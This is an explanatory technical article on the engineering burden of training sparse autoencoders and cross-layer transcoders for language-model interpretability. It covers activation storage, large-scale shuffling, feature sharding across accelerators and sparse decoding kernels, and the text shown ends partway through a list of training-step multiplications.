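# The Engineering Burden of Sparse Autoencoder Training and Interpretability Tooling

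## Sparse autoencoders and the steps of training one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into units a person can try to interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. It descends from sparse coding, an older technique in neuroscience and signal processing, and by mid-2024 laboratories were applying it to production-scale models. The mathematics fits on half a page, and most of the difficulty lies in the engineering. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe training more than 400 SAEs at Google DeepMind on the company's open Gemma 2 models. They warn that SAEs can be "highly expensive and difficult to train", and that the cost limits research outside industry.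 How much of this work shared software and AI coding agents can take over depends on the tasks involved.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point along the way the model holds a vector of numbers for that token. This vector is the activation. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream:

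$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell$$

Researchers can choose which site to study. A site is a combination of a model, a layer and a position in that layer, such as the MLP output or the residual stream after the MLP.

Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several concepts with no visible connection. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then takes part in many directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise in networks that have neurons to spare, and dictionary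 methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Training an SAE therefore relies on the unproven assumption that the picture of sparse directions is roughly right.

### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder, loss

An SAE swaps the model's own coordinates for a much longer list of directions, with a rule that only a few may be in use at once. For an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers, the encoder computes $M$ values, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

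$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. An SAE with 131,072 latents trained on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is small only relative to that model, since its two matrices hold about 940 million weights.

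The original recipe uses a ReLU for $\sigma$, which turns negative values into zero, and trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' values, which pushes them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, written $L_0$, but that number changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can't minimize it. Penalizing the sum instead has a side effect called shrinkage, which is that it also lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active.

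Three newer rules avoid this. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so a hard token can use more latents than an easy one. JumpReLU leaves a latent's value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK and BatchTopK don't need $\lambda$, but JumpReLU still uses it to penalize the number of nonzero latents. JumpReLU also needs an approximate gradient, which adds another setting to tune.

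None of these losses measures whether a person can understand the result, which is the reason to call the learned unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept it may represent.

A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, so it imitates a computation where an SAE only describes a state. The attraction, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain, is that once the analyst holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents become linear, and one can trace which latent drives which. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets the latents of one layer write to that layer and all later ones. With $f_\ell$ for the latents of layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

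$$\hat{y}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} f_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, gives this sum with a strict inequality. This is probably a mistake, because it would leave the first layer with only a bias. Every pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix, which makes CLTs very large.

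### The pipeline, and its silent failures

Training begins with running the language model on text, which determines the activations the SAE learns from. Gemma Scope used between 4 and 16 billion tokens per SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used contexts of 64 tokens throughout *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), so their training included no activations from deep inside a long document. Lieberum and colleagues also discard the activations of padding and of the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Code that omits this step raises no error, but the SAE then trains partly on the formatting of the data.

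Next, code attached to the running model (a hook) reads the activations at the chosen site. Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, and the vector has the same number of dimensions before and after normalization. If the hook is on the wrong side of that step, the SAE will still train and its loss will fall, but the dictionary will describe different activations from the ones its label names. The same error can happen with layer numbers, because Gemma Scope counts from zero and a user who counts from one will get vectors of the right shape from a neighbouring layer.

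The activations then go to disk, or stream straight into training. The cost of the first option is a multiplication:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{sites} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, give the 9B model a width of 3,584 and 42 layers. Four billion tokens at one site, with two bytes per number, take $4 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, or about 29 TB. All 42 residual-stream sites take about 1.2 PB. The same four billion tokens as plain four-byte token numbers would fit in 16 GB. Lieberum and colleagues provide a check on the formula: they stored 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number and report about 100 TiB for one site of this model, where the multiplication gives 104. (Their whole project, with more sites and models, saved about 20 PiB.)

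Storing activations is still usually better than streaming them. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again, and a team that tunes settings will want to reuse them many times. Streaming makes sense when disks are small or slow, or when the team knows its settings in advance. Disk speed matters because an SAE is shallow and trains on each batch quickly. In Gemma Scope, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, which at four bytes per number means reading 1.3 GB per second for a single SAE. If the cache is compressed, the SAE learns to reconstruct the compressed activations, and a loss computed against those same activations can't detect the damage.

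Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have related activations, so the pipeline has to shuffle the activations before batching them. Perfectly shuffling 29 TB takes substantial computing resources. Lieberum and colleagues instead shuffle within buckets of about a million activations, or about 240 batches. They speculate that a perfect shuffle would add little, but did not test this systematically. The only sign of a bad shuffle may be a somewhat worse loss, and a team with a single run has no other loss to compare it with.

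A sparse autoencoder has only two weight matrices, but training one can go wrong in several ways. Raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so a value of $\lambda$ tuned on one layer would have a different effect on the next. Gemma Scope avoids this by dividing the activations at each site by a fixed number. The $L_1$ penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser, because halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Trainers prevent this by resetting each column to length one after every update or, as Templeton and colleagues do, by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column. Gao and colleagues report two more problems that appear only at scale. Their averaged gradients were often so small that a constant in the optimizer, included to prevent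 division by zero, distorted the updates until they lowered it to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$. An auxiliary term in their loss also very occasionally came out as "not a number", and they set it to zero when that happened to keep the run from collapsing.

During and after training, someone has to count dead latents, which never or almost never activate and so waste capacity. The loss doesn't show how many there are. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations even though roughly 65% of its latents were dead. The count also depends on the definition. Templeton and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, call a latent dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues suggest, as an example, a cut-off at an activation rate of 0.01%, but say it should vary with the setting. That cut-off would be too high for Templeton and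 colleagues' largest dictionary, where fewer than 300 of the 34 million latents are active per token, so the average latent activates on less than 0.001% of tokens. Percentages of dead latents from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Evaluation starts from two numbers, sparsity ($L_0$) and explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A third test puts the reconstruction back into the language model and sees how much worse it predicts text. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ for the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ for the loss with the activation set to zero, the "loss recovered" is

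$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

The score can make an SAE look much better than it is, because the baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this kind of measure, but the model with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A separate problem arises with BatchTopK if the evaluator keeps the training rule instead of switching to a fixed threshold, because the latents active on one text then depend on which other texts are in its batch.

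Finally, the pipeline runs the trained SAE over fresh text and collects the passages on which each latent is most active, so that a person or a language model can guess what the latent represents. Draye and colleagues keep a running list of the top passages per latent over, for example, 10 million tokens. The guess is often too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" still scores high on a common test, because the test mostly measures whether an explanation covers the cases where the latent activates and gives little weight to false positives. A list of top passages also doesn't reveal feature absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on "short" because a more specific latent activates instead.

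### Three kinds of burden

A team does some of this work once, such as designing the storage layout, setting up the servers that feed many trainers from one disk, and writing the code that splits a dictionary across chips.

Other work has to be repeated for each new model. When McDougall and colleagues moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, they kept the shuffling and, for single-layer dictionaries, the way work was divided across chips. They changed the sparsity penalty to target a chosen number of active latents, lengthened its warm-up from 10,000 steps to 50,000, and generated new training text for the chat-tuned models from the models' own replies. Adapting the existing setup was not enough for dictionaries that span several layers, which needed sparse computation routines, much more splitting across devices and a new way of setting the starting weights.

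After each training run, someone has to judge whether the result is sound. Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary. The closest thing to a common standard is SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public test suite that scores an SAE on eight metrics in four groups: whether single latents match known concepts, whether a language model can explain them, how faithful the reconstruction is, and whether separate concepts are represented by separate latents. A single script is meant to run everything in one to two hours per SAE. The suite came with more than 200 SAEs for comparison, and those with better sparsity and reconstruction scores did not reliably do better on practical tasks.

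The suite's scores are harder to interpret than to produce. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, which test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and spares others. In some settings, those scores fell as training went on, which would favor a less trained SAE. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those were plain reconstruction measures. This part of the audit covers one layer of one 2-billion-parameter model, so the exact tally may not hold elsewhere. Still, people mostly want a benchmark to help them choose between similar training settings, and a single run can favor one setting by chance.

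A task counts as absorbed when a researcher without specialist skill can get it done correctly through a library or a coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Correctness is the demanding requirement, because code can run without an error and still produce the wrong data. If a one-line library call saves activations from the wrong side of a normalization step, for example, the task is not absorbed. A task that is absorbed for one model also may not be for the next, if the next has a different layout or doesn't fit on one machine.

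## What laboratories built to store, shuffle and retrieve activations

Shuffling activations takes one line of code if they fit in a machine's memory, but larger datasets make it an engineering project. Anthropic's post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives the fullest account of this change, describing two problems the company encountered while developing its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Laboratories have since built much larger stores of activations, but few have described them in as much detail.

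### Anthropic's first shuffle and its replacement

At first Anthropic's training data fit on a single GPU. When the data outgrew it, the team wanted a shuffle they could write quickly, so they split the work into $K$ jobs. They drew a random order for the whole dataset and assigned each job $1/K$ of the output. Each job read all the training data and wrote the items in its share to disk.

The trouble with this design is that adding jobs doesn't reduce how much each job has to read. By the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the SAE paper Anthropic published in October 2023, the dataset had reached 100 billion data points of 1 KB each, or 100 TB. At 1 GB per second, one job needs about 28 hours to read that. If each job can hold 100 GB in memory, the shuffle takes 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 PB in order to rearrange 100 TB. (The speed and the number of jobs are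 illustrative. Anthropic reports only that the shuffle took hours at first and days later.)

For the replacement, Anthropic extended a method from *How to shuffle a big dataset*, a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. The method goes through the data twice. The first pass reads the items in order and appends each one to a randomly chosen file, or "pile", out of, say, 1,000. The second pass loads one pile at a time into memory, shuffles it and adds it to the output. The shuffle is fair because the method is equivalent to giving each item a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by it. With 1,000 piles, the choice of pile sets the first three decimal digits of that number, and the shuffle within the pile sets the rest.

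The two-pass method is fast because disks read contiguous data much faster than scattered items. Jane Street's test dataset had 220 million examples of 9 KB each, about 2 TB before compression. At the measured speeds, fetching the examples one by one in random order would take 2.75 years, while the two-pass method takes about a day. Compression accounts for much of the gap, but even with uncompressed data on fast local disks, reading in order was 48 times as fast as reading at random.

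Two passes are enough only if every pile fits in memory. Anthropic's version removes that limit by adding passes:

1. The dataset goes to $N$ jobs, each of which reads $1/N$ of it.
2. Each job shuffles its part and writes it out as $K$ files of equal size.
3. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first $1/K$ of the final dataset, the second files hold the second $1/K$, and so on.
4. Each of these $K$ groups still needs a shuffle of its own. If a group fits in memory, one job can finish it. Otherwise the group goes through the same steps again.

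(Anthropic's text counts $N$ leftover shuffles where it should probably count $K$.)

In Anthropic's example, a job holds 100 GB in memory and writes one hundred files of 1 GB, so each pass makes the groups that still need shuffling 100 times smaller. One pass can shuffle 100 GB, two passes 10 TB, three passes 1 PB and four passes 100 PB. Anthropic's own 100 TB would therefore need three passes. The first leaves groups of 1 TB, the second leaves groups of 10 GB, and the third shuffles those in memory. Together the three passes read 300 TB and write 300 TB, whereas the old design would have read 100 PB with jobs of the same size.

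Because the files are the same size, every part of the input contributes exactly the same amount to every part of the output. A truly random order would not guarantee this, but the difference seems unlikely to harm an SAE. Anthropic reports that its team stopped thinking about shuffling after the change.

### Finding example texts for millions of latents

Anthropic's second problem came after training, when the team had to collect texts that activate each latent, including examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The team searched 100 million tokens for these examples, for dictionaries with millions of latents. It had already cached the language model's activations for these tokens in cloud storage, so it didn't have to run the model again.

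The search first runs jobs that each process one slice of the dataset and one group of latents. For each latent, the job keeps the $K$ tokens with the highest activation and another $10K$ random tokens that activate the latent at all. A second pass divides the work by latent only and merges each latent's partial lists into one list for the whole dataset.

A single token doesn't tell a reader much, so the display also has to show how strongly the latent activates on the surrounding tokens. Anthropic first divided this step by latent too, with each job loading the stored activations around the examples for a group of latents. But the examples were scattered across the dataset, so a job couldn't easily read only the parts it needed. Anthropic doesn't give a value for $K$. If it were 10, a job with 10,000 latents would have to look up 1.1 million examples among 100 million tokens, either by making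 about a million small reads or by reading nearly everything. Having every job read everything had already caused problems in the first shuffle.

The team fixed this by adding a pass divided by dataset. Each job reads one slice of the stored activations from start to end and saves the activations needed for each group of latents to a separate file. The final pass is divided by latent, so each job opens only the files for its own latents, computes the activations on the surrounding tokens and writes them in a format the website can display. Like the shuffle, this method reads everything once in order, distributes it among files and processes the files afterwards, but it assigns items to files by latent rather than at random.

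Outside researchers can skip this work for some published dictionaries. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. The release page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, offers databases of the examples that activate each latent most strongly, because most independent researchers would struggle to run the model. Neuronpedia, a public website, serves more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, including those for Gemma Scope 2. Anyone who trains a new dictionary still has to produce the examples.

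### One disk read for several training runs

At Google DeepMind, reading the data fast enough was harder than shuffling it. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within buckets, so they didn't need passes like Anthropic's. They stored the activations on hard drives as raw bytes, in files of 10 to 20 GiB. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 42 layers with three sites each, and at about 100 TiB per site, the 126 sites take up about 12 PiB. Adding the 2-billion-parameter model brings the total to about 17 PiB. The rest of the roughly 20 PiB they stored was for longer runs for the widest dictionaries, activations from the 27-billion-parameter model and a reserve of extra tokens.

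Training a single SAE on the 9B model required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, and the team usually wanted several SAEs for the same site, with different sparsity settings. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs if each sparsity level is counted separately, or about five versions of each SAE in the main release. Five independent runs would have read the same files five times, at a combined rate of more than 5 GiB per second.

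Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training runs. Each site had several servers, and each server handled one contiguous slice of the data. A server kept a buffer of batches in memory, sent them to trainers on request, and continually replaced the oldest batches with new ones from disk. One read could therefore serve every trainer for that site.

Trainers run at different speeds, because some have wider dictionaries and some crash or lose their machines to other jobs. Each trainer therefore kept a list of the batches it had processed. If it fell behind and missed some, the servers could go through the dataset again and supply them.

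With this design, trainers at the same site may receive different data, in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency easily justified this, and for a release of finished SAEs it probably did. But it makes it harder to compare two of these SAEs and attribute the difference to a setting. The effect may be small with billions of tokens per run, but it could still confuse comparisons between close variants, which differ only slightly.

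Gemma Scope 2 was about five times larger. McDougall and colleagues reported in December 2025 that they had stored approximately 110 PB of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Some of the new dictionaries, such as crosscoders, also made new demands on the data. A crosscoder is an SAE that trains on activations from several layers at once. Each training example for the release's four-layer crosscoders consists of four activations from the same token, so a batch is four times as large and the stored data for all four layers has to be in the same order. If one layer's data were in a different order, the vectors would still have the right shape and training would still run, but each example would combine activations from unrelated tokens.

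### Accounts from 2026

The most detailed recent account is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which Anderson, Byun and Fross published in February 2026. They collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Three billion tokens at one layer took up about 33 TB after compression. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in about six hours, writing roughly 1.5 GB per second in total. Background threads moved the activations from the GPU to ordinary memory, compressed them and wrote them to disk, so that slow disks wouldn't hold up the model.

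These 33 TB are only a third of what Anthropic had to shuffle in 2023 for a model with one layer and 512 neurons, which Goodfire describes as a toy model. Anthropic had 100 billion data points and Goodfire had 3 billion. Anthropic gives the size of a data point as 1 KB, which matches 512 numbers at two bytes each. Activations take more compute to produce with a larger language model, but their volume on disk depends far more on how many tokens and sites a team wants.

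The Goodfire account also shows how a stored activation can lose its connection to the text it came from. The software that ran Kimi K2 packs tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks that it processes at different times. Goodfire's code therefore has to separate the texts again and label each activation with its text and position before saving it. Wrong labels wouldn't affect SAE training, which ignores them, so the mistake would only be noticed when someone looked up a latent's strongest examples and got the wrong passages.

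The SAE suites for Alibaba's Qwen models come with much less information. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Its section on training is less than a page of text plus a table, with no figures for tokens, storage or hardware. Storing the residual stream at all 272 layers of the seven models for just a billion tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 1.8 PB. Outsiders can't tell whether the team had petabytes of disk or found a way to train without storing everything.

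*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate SAE suite, also from Alibaba, for the chat-tuned Qwen3 models. The team used 14 GPUs and had about nine billion tokens of public text for training. For the smallest model, with 28 layers and three sites per layer, a complete activation cache at two bytes per number would take about 3.1 PB. The paper describes the text, the GPUs and the optimizer settings, but not what the team did with the activations. For Qwen3-8B they released SAEs for only the first nine of 36 layers, and they don't explain why. They promise to publish the code later.

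Smaller projects can avoid most of this. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies models of gene activity, one of which produced 336 GB of activations across 18 layers. The project ran on Apple hardware, kept the activations in ordinary array files and trained each SAE on a sample of a million positions, which at 4.6 GB fits in a laptop's memory. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline with no disk cache. It draws documents from a pool, runs the language model on them and shuffles the activations in a buffer of a million tokens. The project trained the SAEs for all layers at the same time to avoid running the model once per SAE, and used 185 GPU hours across all its models. Projects can also store fewer activations and train on them repeatedly, which cut storage by a factor of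 8 to 64 in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026).

Buffers and buckets mix activations well only if the text isn't already grouped by type. Jane Street gives the example of a training set with 50,000 pictures of cats followed by 50,000 of dogs. Shuffling 10,000 pictures at a time barely mixes them, because the buffer contains only cats until halfway through. The same happens with a buffer of a million activations if the corpus is sorted by source, with all the code before all the news. Drawing the documents in random order beforehand fixes this and takes little work, but engineers have to know that it's necessary.

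### How far to trust these accounts

The accounts are good evidence of what the laboratories built. The people who did the work wrote them, and the numbers are mostly consistent when multiplied out. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how much work it was, because none gives person-hours.

The closest thing to a record of labour is the author contributions statement in the Gemma Scope 2 paper, which credits Callum McDougall with most of the project. He adapted training code that Lieberum and Varma had mainly designed for the first release, and others did supporting work such as evaluations. So one researcher with an existing codebase, expert colleagues and Google's infrastructure could lead a project that stored about 110 PB. This suggests that much of the engineering work is done in the first project and that the second takes far less. The statement doesn't show how long the first project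 took, or how well someone without those colleagues would have done.

Anthropic addressed its post to engineers, asked them to apply, and argued that engineering would be a major bottleneck in interpretability. The team had 18 members and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers. Goodfire's post also ends with an invitation to apply. A company that is hiring will naturally write about problems that engineers find interesting, so the two problems Anthropic describes may not be the ones that took most of its time.

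The accounts also cover only projects that worked. Anthropic describes its slow first shuffle because it has a better one to report. No laboratory here describes a dataset it had to discard, or a suite it abandoned because the data was unmanageable.

Even successful projects leave out details that others need. The Qwen Team removed activations with extremely large norms before training because they made the reconstruction objective unstable, but did not specify the cut-off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates SAEs from several laboratories, therefore tests guesses of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. A library developer or coding agent reproducing the pipeline from the Qwen paper would also have to guess.

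### Automating a problem that isn't new

Anthropic writes that a distributed shuffle that scales "isn't a novel or cutting-edge problem". Jane Street says its own algorithm isn't new either, and that people keep reinventing it. General-purpose software can already do much of this work. *Shuffling data*, a page in the manual for the distributed computing library Ray, lists several ready-made methods. *annbatch unlocks terabyte-scale training of biological data in anndata* (2026) presents a library for biologists that reads random chunks from disk, shuffles them in memory and writes them back, so memory use depends on a limit the user sets, not on the size of the dataset.

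This makes shuffling one of the more promising parts of the pipeline to hand over to a coding agent. The agent doesn't need to invent anything, and the result is easy to check. The number of items should stay the same, and neighbouring items should come from different texts. Finding example texts is similar, since grouping records by a label is just as familiar to engineers who work with large datasets.

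Ready-made tools still leave users to choose a shuffling method. One of Ray's options randomizes only the order in which it reads the files, which would leave neighbouring tokens inside each file next to each other. In annbatch, larger chunks make the job faster and the order less random. *Same model, better performance* (2025) describes how such a choice went wrong in BEND, a benchmark for models of DNA. BEND stored the models' outputs in genome order and shuffled them only through a buffer, which did not mix them thoroughly. The degree of mixing depended on the buffer's size and the number of data-loading processes, so two people could run the same code with different settings for their machines and train on differently ordered data without seeing an error.

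Anthropic could have built the scalable version of its first shuffle from the start, but the team decided against it because many research ideas fail and it doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure until one succeeds. Agents may now make the scalable code easy enough to write that teams don't have to guess whether an idea will succeed before building it. But running a full shuffle still takes substantial computing resources when the dataset is larger than fast memory, according to *The benefits of full data shuffle, now with optimal I/O cost*, and finding less demanding substitutes is still a research problem. It's also unclear whether a full shuffle is worth those resources for SAEs, since Lieberum and colleagues only speculate that their buckets were good enough.

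## Training dictionaries across many accelerators

Once the activations are on disk, the next limit is the memory of the accelerators (GPUs or Google TPUs) that do the training. Training a dictionary takes far more memory than storing its weights, because each weight also needs a gradient and the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. In 32-bit precision (fp32), each of these four numbers takes four bytes, so training needs 16 bytes per parameter.

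By that count, the SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B needs about 15 GB, which fits easily on an 80 GB Nvidia H100. An SAE with a million latents on the same model has 7.5 billion weights and needs 120 GB, which is too much for one H100.

CLTs reach the limit on much smaller language models. The main example that Draye and colleagues give for their library, CLT-Forge, is a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The CLT has 65,536 latents per layer, so each of its matrices holds $2{,}048 \times 65{,}536 \approx 134$ million weights. With one encoder per layer and one decoder per pair of layers, counting each layer's pair with itself, that makes:

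$$\text{encoders: } 16 \times 134\text{M} \approx 2.1\text{B}, \qquad \text{decoders: } \frac{16 \times 17}{2} \times 134\text{M} \approx 18.3\text{B}$$

The total is 20.4 billion parameters, well over ten times as many as the language model has. At 16 bytes each, they take 326 GB, assuming Adam, fp32 throughout and a separate decoder for every pair. This figure excludes biases and the data being processed.

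Draye and colleagues' published parameter formula gives a lower total, 18.3 billion parameters or 292 GB, because it leaves out the 16 decoders that write to their own layer. Their equation for the CLT omits them too. The documentation of another open library, Tigges's *Cross-Layer Coding* (2025), includes same-layer decoders in its count of 78 for the 12 layers of GPT-2. The CLT-Forge run used less memory than fp32 would need, because it kept the weights in BF16, a two-byte format. If the gradients and both averages stayed in four bytes, as the library's README seems to indicate, the total with same-layer decoders is 286 GB. That still takes at least four H100s before any data is loaded.

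### Three ways to divide the work

Data parallelism puts a full copy of the dictionary on every device and gives each device different tokens. After each batch, the devices average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which keeps the copies identical. This is the simplest scheme and it speeds up training, but it doesn't help with memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, but each would still have to fit the full 326 GB in its own 80 GB.

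Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also gives each device different tokens, but each device stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and averages. Computation requires complete weights, so the devices assemble each layer just before using it and discard it afterwards. This suits language models because a device holds only one complete layer at a time and can fetch the next while it computes. An SAE has just two large matrices, so assembling one means holding half the dictionary's weights, and there is little computation to overlap with the transfer. Gao and colleagues therefore considered FSDP inapplicable to their SAEs, along with pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different devices.

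The objection is weaker for a CLT, which has 152 matrices in the Llama example. FSDP would still have to move all their weights between devices for every batch. Draye and colleagues consider FSDP suboptimal for CLTs and expect it to run into memory limits at larger scales, but their plot compares feature sharding with ordinary data parallelism, not FSDP.

Feature sharding assigns each device a permanent slice of the latents, with the matching parts of the encoders and decoders. All devices receive the same tokens. Each computes the values of its own latents and their contribution to the output, and the sum of the contributions is the reconstruction. For one decoder split over $G$ devices:

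$$\hat{y} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} W_{\text{dec}}^{(g)} f^{(g)}$$

The devices exchange these partial outputs but not the weights. After summing the outputs, each device can compute the reconstruction error and, from it, the gradients for its own slice.

For the Llama CLT on eight GPUs, with 8,192 tokens per batch and fp32, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Memory per GPU | Exchanged per batch | Where it fails |
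|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 326 GB | 20.4 billion gradients | The dictionary outgrows one device |
| FSDP | 41 GB, plus the weights in use | 20.4 billion weights for each of two passes, then the gradients | Few layers, so transfers hold up the computation |
| Feature sharding | 41 GB | 268 million partial outputs | Small dictionaries, because every device needs the whole batch |

Feature sharding exchanges about 1/76 as many numbers as data parallelism here. This advantage shrinks as the batch grows, because feature sharding exchanges partial outputs for every token, while the gradients exchanged in data parallelism stay the same size.

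The weakness with small dictionaries appeared in the first Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues used as much data parallelism as possible for SAEs with 16,384 latents and as much feature sharding as possible for all the wider ones. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B takes 59 MB. Data parallelism splits the batch among eight chips, but feature sharding copies all of it to each chip, for a total of 470 MB. For a small SAE, copying that much from the host computer takes longer than the training step. For a large SAE, the step is longer and the all-reduce of the gradients becomes the slow part. Lieberum and colleagues recommend the smallest degree of data parallelism at which copying takes slightly less time than the training step. After this kind of tuning, their SAE with 131,072 latents ran at about 51% of the theoretical speed of its eight TPUs.

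In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, splitting it 512 ways, or roughly 32,000 latents per slice, and combining this with data parallelism. Their TopK rule keeps only the $k$ largest latents overall, which can't be identified from one slice alone, so the devices had to exchange candidates before decoding. To limit the traffic, the researchers capped how many candidates each slice could send, apparently at twice its even share, so a slice with unusually many strong latents could lose some.

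They also used batches of 131,072 tokens, because larger batches reduce the overhead of splitting the work. Earlier work typically used 2,048 or 4,096. In a test on GPT-2, they reached the same loss with different batch sizes as long as they adjusted the other settings. They write that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales.

Feature sharding can also go wrong without an error message. A data loader for ordinary data parallelism gives each device different tokens. With that loader, feature sharding would add up partial outputs from unrelated tokens, and the run would continue because all the shapes match. Tigges's library turns off data splitting for this reason. The mistake is easy to test for, because a small dictionary should give the same reconstruction on one GPU as on several, apart from rounding.

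### Skipping the zeros

Splitting a dictionary solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the total arithmetic, most of which is multiplication by zero. An ordinary ("dense") matrix multiplication in the decoder includes every latent, active or not. At the end of training, the Llama CLT had an average of 22.5 active latents, presumably per layer. Dense decoding takes 18.3 billion multiplications per token, but the active latents account for only about 6 million.

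A kernel is a routine that runs on the accelerator. A sparse kernel takes the list of active latents, reads only their rows of the decoder, multiplies each row by its latent's value and adds up the results. CLT-Forge does this in one operation with `embedding_bag`, a PyTorch function that looks up rows in a table and sums them.

Sparse decoding does fewer multiplications than dense decoding but isn't always faster. Draye and colleagues found that it was faster only below about 20 active latents for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the model, 50 for one 16 times as wide, and 100 for one 32 times as wide. At these thresholds, about 0.12% to 0.15% of the latents are active, so the dense method takes the same time despite doing more than 600 times as many multiplications. The likely reason is that accelerators do dense multiplication efficiently, loading a block of weights once and reusing it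 for many tokens, whereas the sparse method reads scattered rows separately for each token.

Early in training far more latents are active, and sparse decoding would be slower. CLT-Forge therefore starts with dense decoding, monitors the number of active latents in each batch and switches when it falls below the crossover. In the Llama run it fell below 100 within the first third of training. (Another passage in the same paper says that specialized kernels are ruled out because the library doesn't impose a fixed number of active latents. It was probably written before the authors added them.)

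Gao and colleagues had gone further in 2024 and used sparse operations for most of the training step. Training an SAE takes six matrix multiplications of about the same size:

1. The encoder computes the latents.
2. The decoder computes the reconstruction.
3. The backward pass computes the gradient of the decoder weights.
4. It computes the gradient of the latents.
5. It computes the gradient of the encoder weights.
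6. It computes the gradient of a bias that the SAE subtracts from its input.

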